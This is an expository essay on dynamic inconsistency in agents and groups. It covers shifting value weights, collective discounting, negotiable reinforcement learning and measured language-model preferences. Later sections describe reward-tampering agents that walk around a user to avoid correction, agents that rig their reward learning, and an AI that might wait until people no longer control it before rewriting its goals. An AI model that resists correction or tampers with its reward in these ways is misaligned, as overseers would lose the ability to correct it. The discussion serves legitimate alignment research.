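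The agent discounts each value exponentially, as Strotz's condition requires, so neither value causes inconsistency on its own. The inconsistency arises because the agent adds the two values together anew each day, discounting from that day. Today it gives tomorrow's play a weight of 0.5 and tomorrow's work a weight of 0.9. When tomorrow comes, it gives both a weight of 1. The weight on that day's play has doubled, while the weight on that day's work has risen by only a ninth, so today's self and tomorrow's self disagree about how to spend the day.

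Foresight may not help. For any fixed choices by later selves, today's self gains 0.2 by playing. If there is a last day, a sophisticated agent uses backward induction and plays every day, although any self with at least four days left would rather they all worked. If the days never end, there is also a consistent plan in which every self works because it expects a single day of play to lead to endless play. Under that plan, working is worth 3.00 and playing 1.00, but the selves may not settle on it. The first self would give up as much as 2.20 to bind the others to its own plan of playing once and then working.

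### Why no fixed weights will do

Pitis proves that the problem is general. No method of combining an agent's values into one ranking can meet all of the following conditions if the combined ranking depends only on the agent's present state and not on how it got there. Each value's ranking and the combined ranking must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and be dynamically consistent. If every value is indifferent between two prospects, the combined ranking must be indifferent too. The method must work for any set of values, whatever their discount rates, and each value must be able to affect the result.

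The proof uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that the combined ranking must be a weighted sum with the same weights everywhere. Dynamic consistency then requires the sum to have a single discount factor. If two plans differ only in how much play they offer from tomorrow on, the combined ranking has to discount that difference as the agent discounts play, by a factor of 0.5. If they differ only in work, it has to discount the difference by a factor of 0.9, so no single factor fits both cases.

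The conflict disappears if all the values have the same discount factor. Pitis notes that researchers who merge reinforcement-learning tasks have assumed a shared discount factor without justifying it.

### Letting the weights shift

The agent can avoid this inconsistency by letting its ranking depend on the past. After each step, it multiplies each value's weight by that value's discount factor.

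| Day | Weight on play | Weight on work | Value of playing that day | Value of working that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.063 | 0.219 |

The agent now plays on the first day and works from the second. On the second day, it values working from then on at 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before working at 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68. The first self compared 3.20 with 3.18, which are the same figures plus 0.5 for its own day of play. The second self wants to work, so it doesn't need the resolve that drinking Kavka's toxin would take.

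The inconsistency arises because the weights stay constant at each decision, and it disappears only if they shift by the right amount. If the weights fell to 0.7 and 0.9 on the second day, play would be worth 0.35 and work 0.27, and the agent would put off work again.

In this example, the weights depend only on how many days have passed. Pitis's result also covers discount factors that vary with what the agent does. If a day of work reduced the weight on play less than a day of play did, two agents could reach the same day with different weights.

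A drawback of consistency is that the first self's preferences govern every later day. By the eleventh day, the weight on play is about 0.001 and the weight on work about 0.35. If a day of play were then worth 100 instead of 0.5, the agent would still choose work, because the play would count for 0.098 and the work for 0.105. Pitis regards this control by the first self as a strong reason not to let dynamic consistency determine what an agent does in the long run.

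One compromise is to reset the weights periodically, which gives the agent a day of play after each reset. Pitis prefers a gradual version called historical discounting. At each step, the agent combines a share η of the shifted weights with a share 1 − η of fresh ones. With η = 1 it follows the first self's plan forever, and with η = 0 it procrastinates. Pitis tries this on an agent that gradually comes to value one day of play in ten. With η = 0.5, it plays for three days before settling into that pattern. With η = 0.9, it plays for one day and works for 14 before settling into it. The first self values the η = 0.9 schedule at 3.105, close to the 3.20 it would get with complete control.

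### Households that can't wait

The same problem arises when people with different discount rates decide together. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) imagine a household, Constantine and Patience, who both discount exponentially, with daily factors of 0.5 and 0.8. They choose the option with the larger total utility. Ten units each today are worth 20 in total, and 15 each tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are a day further off, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. When the day comes, they add up their utilities again and take the 10.

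The household becomes more patient about the distant future because Constantine's share of the total shrinks faster. The household's combined weight is multiplied by 0.65 from today to tomorrow, but by about 0.80 from the tenth day to the eleventh. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of this kind is biased towards the present if its members have the same utility function but different discount factors. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the combined discount function is 1/(1 + *t*), the same one that made the sailor revise his plan for the water. Jackson and Yariv suggest that a single person with several motives could appear present-biased for the same reason.

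If the group used its members' average discount factor, it would be consistent, but it could choose an option that every member likes less than an available alternative. Suppose one member has a discount factor of 0 and cares only about today, while another has a factor of 1 and counts every day equally. The table adapts an example from Jackson and Yariv and shows amounts for three successive days.

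| Amounts | Value with factor 0 | Value with factor 1/2 | Value with factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Both members prefer B to A, but a group that used the average discount factor of 1/2 would choose A. Jackson and Yariv prove that if everyone's discount factor is different, a collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences and meets their definition of consistency must follow a single member.

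Voting doesn't solve the problem either. If a third member has a discount factor of 1/2, majorities prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. So an agent that settles conflicts by a vote among its values could have cyclic preferences, like the professor whom the dean exploits.

### What the laboratory planners did

Jackson and Yariv also asked 60 people in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, to choose on behalf of others. The experimenters assigned the discount factors, so any inconsistency would come from combining preferences and not from the members' own impatience. In one task, a member with a factor of 0.2 and another with a factor of 0.9 could each receive 105 units immediately or 160 a period later. The immediate amount was worth 105 to each member, while the later amount was worth 32 to the first and 144 to the second. When both options were delayed by another period,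 the smaller amount was worth 21 to the first member and 95 to the second, and the larger amount was worth 6 and 130.

A planner who maximises the total takes the 105 in the first case and the 160 in the second, as more than a third of the subjects did. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) classed three quarters of the planners as present-biased and fewer than 2 percent as time consistent, across three pairs of choices like this one. About a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also seemed to care about how equally the members fared.

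However, Millner and Heal (2016) point out in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that nobody in the experiment revisited a choice after a period had passed. The results show that the planners' preferences were not stationary, but they don't show that anyone would have abandoned a plan, because a planner with correctly shifting weights would make the same two choices and then stick to both. The one-day tests that Halevy criticised have the same limitation.

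Millner and Heal argue that the impossibility result for groups has the same gap, because it assumes the group judges the future the same way at every date. They prove that a planner who uses a weighted sum can be consistent if each member's weight shrinks over time by that member's own discount factor. This is Pitis's rule. Tomorrow, Constantine's weight would be 0.5 and Patience's 0.8. Taking 10 would then be worth 13 and waiting for 15 would be worth 13.35, so the household would wait as planned.

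Some households may behave like this. Millner and Heal cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, who strongly reject a model with one discount factor and fixed weights but find considerable support for one in which the weights shift.

### The inheritance and the oil field

Whether the weights should shift depends partly on who bears the consequences. In another example from Millner and Heal, a planner divides a large inheritance equally between 60-year-old twins, Ada and Bertha. Ada spends her half quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who still gave them equal weights and ignored the past would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair. A consistent planner would leave Bertha's money alone, because Ada has already benefited from her own half.

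Millner and Heal's other example is a country that must decide how much oil to extract each year. Each generation is likely to weigh the opinions of the people then alive, without reducing anyone's weight to keep to an earlier plan. Millner and Heal think fixed weights describe this case better, though they don't claim that fixed weights are right.

The procrastinator could resemble either case. If its selves are one agent, the first day's play is a benefit it has already had, like Ada's spending. If each self stands alone, as Hedden holds, the second day's self is more like a new generation, and an earlier self's play gives it no reason to accept a smaller weight on play.

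### A cake and a bet

Shifting weights can also be part of an agreement between people with different beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour itself.

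If the robot always splits the cake, each owner gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. So both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

No fixed weights produce this policy. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that the robot splits the cake whatever its colour if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds. If her weight is above two thirds, Alice always gets the whole cake, and if it is below one third, Bob does. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between two divisions, but even if it chooses between them by colour, one owner expects less than 27.

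The robot has to multiply each owner's weight by the probability that the owner gave to what it has seen. If the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake is red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and splitting it scores (0.45 + 0.05) × 20 = 10.

The shift is more gradual when the owners are less confident. Suppose there is a series of cakes, and Alice thinks each one is 60 percent likely to be red, while Bob thinks each one is 60 percent likely to be green. After one red cake, Alice has 60 percent of the total weight, so the robot still splits that cake. After a second red cake, she has about 69 percent, so the robot gives her all of that one.

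Critch proves that every efficient policy, meaning one that can't be improved for one owner without hurting the other, follows this rule for some pair of starting weights. The proof uses an imaginary coin toss that decides whether the world works as Alice believes and her utility counts, or whether it works as Bob believes and his counts. The starting weights are the chances of the two results, and the robot updates them like any other probabilities. Critch suggests that a person who followed such a policy might feel the shift as discovering the answer to a moral question.

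Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, demonstrated the rule with a simulated robot on a grid. The first owner wanted it to reach one goal and believed that its moves always succeeded. The second wanted it to reach another goal and believed that one move in five failed. In a world where moves always succeeded, the robot set off for the second owner's goal but turned towards the first owner's after eight successful moves. By then, the ratio of the second owner's weight to the first's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, of its starting value. In a world where moves could fail, the robot's first move failed, and it immediately stopped giving any weight to the first owner, who had ruled failure out.

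### If someone reopens the agreement

The cake policy is consistent because the shift in weights is part of the original plan. Before seeing the cake, the robot already ranks giving Alice all of a red cake above splitting it. It keeps that ranking afterwards because its new weights use the same probabilities it used to compare whole policies.

Suppose instead that the robot goes back to equal weights after seeing that the cake is red. Splitting the cake now scores 20 and giving it all to Alice scores 15, so it splits the cake. It would do the same with a green cake. Each owner would then get 20, although both had preferred a policy they expected to give them 27. As with the procrastinator, returning to the original weights at each decision defeats the plan.

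Bob has a reason to ask for this, since a red cake leaves him with nothing and a split would give him 20. Critch and Russell accept that the agreement works only if the owners are still willing to uphold it once they know who has won. In the grid experiment, Desai and colleagues estimated what the losing owner would expect at each step. The owner of the second goal remained hopeful until the robot turned away from that goal, and then had much less reason to keep cooperating.

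The owners could also regret the bet for a better reason. They both expect 27, but they can't both be right. If each colour is equally likely, the bet gives each of them 15 on average, and they would have done better to split the cake. Pitis similarly argues that, under Desai and colleagues' proposal, the bargain is socially worse than it needs to be when the agent knows more than the people it serves, and that it would be better to bring their beliefs together.

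### What the agent must remember

None of these repairs requires the agent to store its full history. Pitis shows that it only needs one number per value, updated at each step, whereas the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If the discount factors never change, the agent only needs to count the days. The robot needs a running probability for each owner and each owner's original beliefs, because it must keep judging Alice's interests by her beliefs and Bob's by his. An agent that loses its record goes back to its starting weights, so the procrastinator would take another day off.

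Pitis's rule fixes the ratio between the weights but not their overall size, which matters if the agent mixes in fresh weights, as in historical discounting. With η = 0.905, the procrastinator works on the second day if it rescales its shifted weights to keep the weight on work at 1 before mixing in the fresh ones, and plays if it doesn't. Pitis treats the choice of scale as an ethical question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

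The starting weights are also unspecified, and they matter more. A policy that serves Alice alone is efficient, but Bob would never agree to it. Critch notes that a workable agreement must give both owners at least what they could get without it, and that the owners may exaggerate those alternatives or misreport their beliefs to get a better deal. The rule also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob learned that Alice had looked in the cake box, he should change his prediction rather than bet against her.

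## Rocks and diamonds: learning agents whose reward function changes

A person can also change an agent's weights directly by correcting the reward function that scores its behaviour. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) study this in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, using a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area.

At every step, the agent's reward is the number of rocks in the goal area times a rock setting, plus the number of diamonds there times a diamond setting. Each setting is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds, but the agent starts with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both settings, but the agent can walk around that square. It can also step on two other squares that flip the settings.

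An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent maximises whatever reward it will receive. On this grid, it sets both numbers to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007. At each step, the agent predicts the outcomes of its plans and scores them with the reward function it has now. At step *k*, it maximises the sum of

*R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ)

over later steps *t*, where *S*ₜ is the state of the grid at step *t* and Θₖ stands for the settings at step *k*. An ordinary agent uses Θₜ, the settings it will have at the time. With Θₖ, flipping a setting no longer makes a future full of rocks and diamonds score higher.

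The remedy makes the agent dynamically inconsistent. It may push rocks into the goal area, receive the correction, and then push them out to make room for diamonds. The correction reverses the signs of the agent's weights, so the new weights are not a positive multiple of the old ones, and the agent ranks outcomes differently before and after it. The correction need not give the agent new information. The agent could know exactly what the user will do and still prefer rocks, because its reward function is not a guess about what the user wants.

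### Going around the user

Everitt and colleagues compare two agents that evaluate plans with their current reward function. The first accounts for the possibility that its later actions will follow a different function. The second ignores this and plans as if its current function will guide all its later actions.

Suppose the agent can bring in either two rocks or one diamond, each object counts once, and the agent loses 0.1 if it walks around the user. The table also includes a resolute agent for comparison.

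| Agent | Route | Brings in | Value by the rocks function | Value by the diamonds function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the change | Around the user | Two rocks | 1.9 | −2.1 |
| Ignores the change | Past the user | One diamond | −1 | 1 |
| Resolute | Past the user | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |

The agent that considers the change is a sophisticated chooser. It foresees that passing the user would lead it to fetch a diamond, which it values at −1, so it goes around the user. Like the shopper's detour, this stops the weights from changing and leaves the agent with a dominated outcome.

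The agent that ignores the change behaves like a naive chooser. It takes the direct route expecting 2 and ends up with −1. Unlike a naive person, though, it need not be mistaken about the future. It could have full information about the correction and still behave this way if its planning left that information out, so warning it would make no difference.

The naive agent, which ignores the coming change to its reward function, does worst of the three by the function it starts with but best by the user's wishes. Naivety hurts someone trying to get what they now want, but it makes an agent easier to correct, because correction works only if the agent's earlier preferences don't prevail. Resolve helped the agent against the trader, but it doesn't help the user here, because the resolute agent accepts the correction and still goes on collecting rocks.

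Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the only reason an agent of the first design could have to influence its reward function is to preserve it, and that an agent of the second design has no reason to influence it. Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the function scores states of the world, not later reward functions. If other agents could read the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The result for the first design also assumes that the function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might tamper with it just to learn from the user's reaction.

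### What each design costs

An agent that considers the change protects its reward function from accidents as well as from the user, which is useful if the function was right to begin with. If there is a chance *w* that the function starts out wrong, the user can expect 1 − 3.1*w* from this agent, using the numbers above. The agent that ignores changes always accepts the correction, but if there is then a chance *a* that an accident switches it back to rocks, the user can expect 1 − 3*a* from it. So the user should prefer the agent that ignores changes if such an accident is less likely than a mistake in the original function.

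An agent that ignores the change also doesn't prepare for it. While collecting rocks, it might push the diamond into a corner, where nobody can get it out, just before the user asks for diamonds. Anyone who can keep changing the settings can also make the agent repeatedly undo its own work, much as the trader did with the naive agent's bookings.

The choice may not always be deliberate. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, naturally account for a change in the reward function, while Q-learning may ignore it. SARSA estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, which a new reward function would alter, whereas Q-learning assumes the agent will next do whatever currently looks best.

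An agent that considers the change must also do more computation, because each self has to predict all the later ones. It can do this by backward induction if there is a last step. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a consistent plan exists even without one, for an agent that knows its discounting is inconsistent and what weights it will have at every age. Their proof ignores all rewards after some date, finds a consistent plan for the shortened problem, and then moves the date later and later. Some of the resulting plans agree on more and more of the early steps, and the plan they converge to is consistent for the endless problem.

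The proof requires that the agent have a finite number of actions at each step and that rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing. It doesn't determine which plan to follow if there are several, which Lattimore and Hutter see as another reason to give agents consistent discounting. Their theorem also covers only weights that depend on the agent's age, whereas on the grid the agent's route determines its weights.

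### A child who asks the wrong parent

Designers can have an agent learn its reward function while it acts. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that such an agent may choose an option that is worse under every reward function it could learn.

In one example, a child adopts whichever career a parent recommends. The child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Success is easier in banking, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. Asking the mother reduces either score by 1.

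| Choice | Score by the banker function | Score by the doctor function | Function the child adopts | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 point higher under both functions, but a child who maximises the score on whichever function they end up with asks the mother, because 9 is more than 1.

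The child's earlier and later selves all want a high score on the reward function the child finally adopts. That shared aim is the problem, because it leads the child to steer towards whichever function is easiest to satisfy. The agent that bypasses the user instead resists a change, because it judges everything by its present function.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a grid containing both parents, some money and a stethoscope, with a loss of 0.1 per step. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Until it asked, it treated the two reward functions as equally likely, so taking the money seemed worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It scored −0.1 by the doctor function, when it could have scored 0.9.

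### Learning that the agent can't steer

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that would prevent such behaviour. One is that the learning process is unriggable, which means that the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over everything that might happen. The child's process is riggable, because asking the mother guarantees the banker function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the process is unriggable, the agent's best policy never involves a sure loss under every candidate reward function.

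The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that facts outside the agent's control determine the reward function and the agent only learns what they are. For example, the process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, because the child gets the same answer from either of them. If each parent is equally likely to name either career, regardless of what the other says, the process is unriggable because the average is the same whichever parent the child asks. But the process can be influenced, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the career.

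An agent can have a reason to influence how its reward function is set even when the process is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward if the other side wins instead. Either way, there is an even chance that it will end up with a reward for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the arrangement, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

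On the grid with rocks and diamonds, an agent could meet the stronger condition by treating the user's correction as evidence about what the user wants. Changing its mind would then be ordinary learning, like finding out that a colleague has done some of the checking. Its earlier and later selves would agree, and if it trusted the user, it would go to the user's square as soon as possible.

But such an agent needs a correct account of how the user's corrections relate to the user's wishes, and it can't learn this from experience because it never observes the true reward. With a wrong account, it may dismiss a real correction. Everitt and colleagues add that it might seek information in harmful ways, such as interrogating the user by force.

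Armstrong and colleagues propose asking what the user would have said if the agent had not interfered. They give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message is not evidence of what the person would have written. However, such an agent may ignore a correction that the user makes only because of something the agent has done.

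Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to get a great deal right in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, so that the agent learns what the user wants but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the process went wrong, the user could then replace it without the agent resisting.

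### Do agents preserve their goals?

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its later versions pursue them too. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) includes goal preservation among the commonly suggested "convergent" goals, which are useful for achieving a very wide range of other goals.

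Whether the argument works depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) describe a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it enter a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose the program would win 60 percent of its games without the change, but would stop trying and win none after it.

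| How the program judges the change | Value of keeping its function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| By the function it will have later | 0.6 | 1 |
| By its present function, foreseeing how it will play | 0.6 | 0 |
| By its present function, assuming it will play as before | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first program replaces its function at once. Only the second has a reason to leave its function alone. The third is indifferent, so it might enter the command by chance. It corresponds to the agent on the grid that ignores changes. Its indifference lets a user correct it, but it also means the program may ruin its own goal. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current function.

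Omohundro's claim is therefore true of some designs and false of others. The agent that ignores changes doesn't try to preserve its reward function, even though it would achieve more by doing so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the same inference for self-preservation, from the premise that it would help agents with many different goals to the conclusion that they are likely to pursue it. The paper points out that an agent may have many final goals, so the premise has to hold for whole sets of goals. On the grid, the agent that considers the change values going around the user 2.9 more than passing the user. If it also valued cooperating with the user at 3, it would accept the correction.

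According to *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, an agent that abandons its goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. A critic of the paper responds with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she paints on the first day and no longer cares on the second, so she never seems to neglect a goal she has. The critic argues that she goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall.

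I think the answer depends on what Marian wants. If she wants the wall to be blue whatever she wants tomorrow, she should press the button, just as the planning self should secure the full check. If she wants it blue only while she has that goal, she loses nothing by letting the goal go. An AI system could have either kind of goal.

### Rewriting preferences or weakening a later self

An agent with inconsistent discounting can't preserve what it now wants by leaving its code alone. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent of a certain kind will not change its utility function or its discounting, because it judges any change by its present function and makes the change only if it is a strict improvement. An agent whose later selves will follow its plan anyway has nothing to gain from such a change. But on Monday, the agent that discounts by 1/(1 + *t*) values Wednesday's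 30 at 10 and the 16 its Tuesday self will take at 8, so it would give up as much as 2 to make its later selves keep its present weights.

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons an AI might not rewrite its preferences in this way, at least at first. For example, it might be unable to, or its goals might include not changing itself. It might wait until people no longer control it, to avoid revealing that it can alter its goals. If it were racing to claim distant resources in an expanding universe, it might not want to spend even a few nanoseconds on the change. Relativity could interfere, because the new weights would depend on elapsed time, which a later self could alter by travelling very fast.

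The remaining reason is that the AI could bind its later self by other means, for example by making it less intelligent or giving it less information, so that it defers to the earlier plan. Suppose one of two buttons pays 16 immediately and the other pays nothing. Monday's self hides which is which, but leaves a trustworthy note that a third button pays 30 on Wednesday. Tuesday's self values a guess between the first two at 8 and the third at 15, so it waits. But if the Wednesday payment falls through, Tuesday's self has only an even chance of finding the 16. Miller and Yampolskiy warn that the method fails when the later self may face too many situations for the earlier one to foresee.

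Miller and Yampolskiy don't establish which of these an AI would do. They expect that a utility function that emerges unpredictably will be inconsistent, because most forms of discounting are inconsistent. But developers don't choose a form at random, and Lattimore and Hutter note that the most common one is exponential discounting, which is consistent. A naive AI would neither rewrite its preferences nor bind itself, so we can predict binding only for agents that account for the disagreement between their current and future preferences.

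Omohundro also allowed exceptions to goal preservation. For example, an AI vulnerable to blackmail might make itself dislike giving in, if blackmailers could see the change and would then leave it alone. Miller and Yampolskiy extend this reasoning to an AI's later selves, whose behaviour it can also improve by changing its preferences.

### When the user's values change

On the grid, the user always wants diamonds, but people's values also change, and AI systems can influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents a person's values by a reward function that an AI's actions can alter. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Under his original values, the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one 100. An AI that scores each moment by Bob's values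 at that moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

Scoring every moment by Bob's initial values avoids this if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him that way, and will try to revive his interest if he loses it. Using initial values can also lead the AI to change a person. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial values encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one.

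Scoring by the person's final values gives the AI even more freedom to influence them, and it resembles the aim that led the child to the wrong parent. Carroll and colleagues compare this scoring to the usual way of training language models on human ratings, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious. One objective it proposes accepts a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. This would allow a tutor to change a student's values if the student would approve both before and after. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test.

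## Language models: measured preferences and a shop run by Claude

Researchers infer a language model's preferences from its choices, because it has no written reward function like that of the agent on the grid with rocks and diamonds. They have done this with money, hotel rooms, jokes and moral dilemmas, and often find that the choices change with the prompt. That by itself doesn't make a model dynamically inconsistent, because a new prompt may describe a different choice. To show inconsistency, an experiment has to give the model the same choice twice, once in advance and once when it is time to choose.

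### Money now or money later

Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 immediately and 0.5 to 30 times that amount some months later. For each delay, they estimated the delayed sum that a model valued as highly as the immediate $1,000. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve. In larger models, the hyperbolic curve fitted better and the exponential curve fitted worse.

Each of these choices started from today, as in the one-day tests of people that Halevy criticised. But a given version of a language model keeps the same parameters, so the same prompt should produce the same range of answers next year. If a model's preferences are non-stationary and time invariant in this way, Halevy's result implies that they are inconsistent. This applies only to a model that faces the later choice with no record of the earlier one, because an agent that has its plan in its notes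 is answering a different prompt.

The disagreement might also be small. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire to measure how steeply models discount delayed rewards. Steepness is given by *k* in the discount factor 1/(1 + *kt*), where *t* is the delay in days. Models had a *k* below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. At 0.005, a model would want $115 to wait 30 days instead of taking $100 today, but only about $108 if both payments were 180 days later. So its choice would reverse only if the later payment were between $108 and $115. For a person with a *k* of 0.013, the range is $112 to $139. But an earlier comparison by Goli and Singh, cited by Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, found models less patient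 than people.

Some of the variation in a model's answers is random, so *EconEvals* (2025) asks each question 20 times, with the order of the options swapped in half of them. The model chooses for a user between $100 now and another sum later. If the answers are consistent enough, the test calculates an implied interest rate and reports it with a reliability score.

Other variation depends on how the model arrives at its answer. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the premium Qwen3-8B required for waiting rose with the delay, as expected, but its size also depended on whether reasoning mode was on. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that written-out reasoning increased present bias in a 4-billion-parameter model but made an 8-billion-parameter model surprisingly patient. This could cause real inconsistency in an agent that reasons at length when it plans but answers quickly when it acts, because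 it would discount differently at the two stages.

Instructions can also change the answers. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model's choices change between a prompt that favours the future and one that favours the present. Under the future-oriented prompts, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose the later options. In such a test, the prompt writer has changed the goal, so a model whose choices change with the prompt is following instructions.

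### Where one model settles the choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also studied the internal activity of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They ran it on pairs of prompts that led to different choices, copied activity from one run into the other, and checked which copies changed the answer. Several methods identified the same layers, 17 to 35. In those layers, time horizons from seconds to centuries form ordered clusters. The activity separates cleanly into "sooner" and "later" only where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins.

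The researchers could then shift the choice in either direction by adding a pattern of activity to the model. At layer 22, this multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, though adding the pattern more strongly made the model's writing worse. This is close to changing a value weight directly, since an internal quantity alters the choice while the options stay the same. But the experimenters made the change, and the study doesn't show that such a change happens by itself between planning and acting.

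The same model kept to its preference when the two options swapped places, as long as the prompt gave no deadline. In 960 investment prompts, it chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mostly on where that option appeared in the prompt. Among 30 models, only frontier ones such as the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time. Value weights can't explain the small model's error, because no weighting of near and distant rewards can make a payment arrive before its deadline.

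### What a harbour view is worth

Reusens and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between two hotel rooms for a user in 240 cases. They worked out from these choices how much each model would pay for features such as a harbour view. The amounts were generally higher than those from a study of human guests. They rose further if the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying, or listed expensive rooms the user had chosen before. They fell if the prompt described a student on a tight budget.

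These shifts are responses to the situation. An assistant ought to spend more for the business traveller than for the student, and it could agree with both decisions in advance. The smaller models that Reusens and colleagues tried had a more basic problem, as some always picked the first room and some appeared to prefer paying more.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) kept the user the same and changed only the form of the question. They gave six models a description of the user's preferences and had them estimate the most the user would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel room. In other prompts, the models compared two offers and estimated how far one price would have to change to make the offers equally good. If both kinds of answer come from a single set of values, the numbers should match. For example, a model that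 values two flights at $400 and $300 should estimate that the first is worth $100 more.

Ford and colleagues found large mismatches, mainly between the two kinds of question. Averaging repeated answers doesn't remove them, so they aren't random errors. An agent could therefore drop a plan just because it valued the options separately when planning and compared them directly when acting. That would be a fault in how it measures value, and its value weights might not have changed.

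### Stable rankings and multiple rankings

Some studies find preferences that are stable in important respects. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. The choices scored at or near the maximum for transitivity, so a trader would find few cycles to exploit. The models also rejected investments with both lower returns and higher risk, and they responded smoothly to small changes. All twelve were risk-averse, and Buchanan and Foster could train an open model to a chosen level of risk aversion with high precision.

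The strength of these preferences was less stable than their order. Moving an investment within the menu, or adding a third investment that was worse than one already there, could change how much a model valued it. These changes mattered only when a model was nearly indifferent. The models made all the study's choices at one moment, so the results don't rule out losses from weights that change later.

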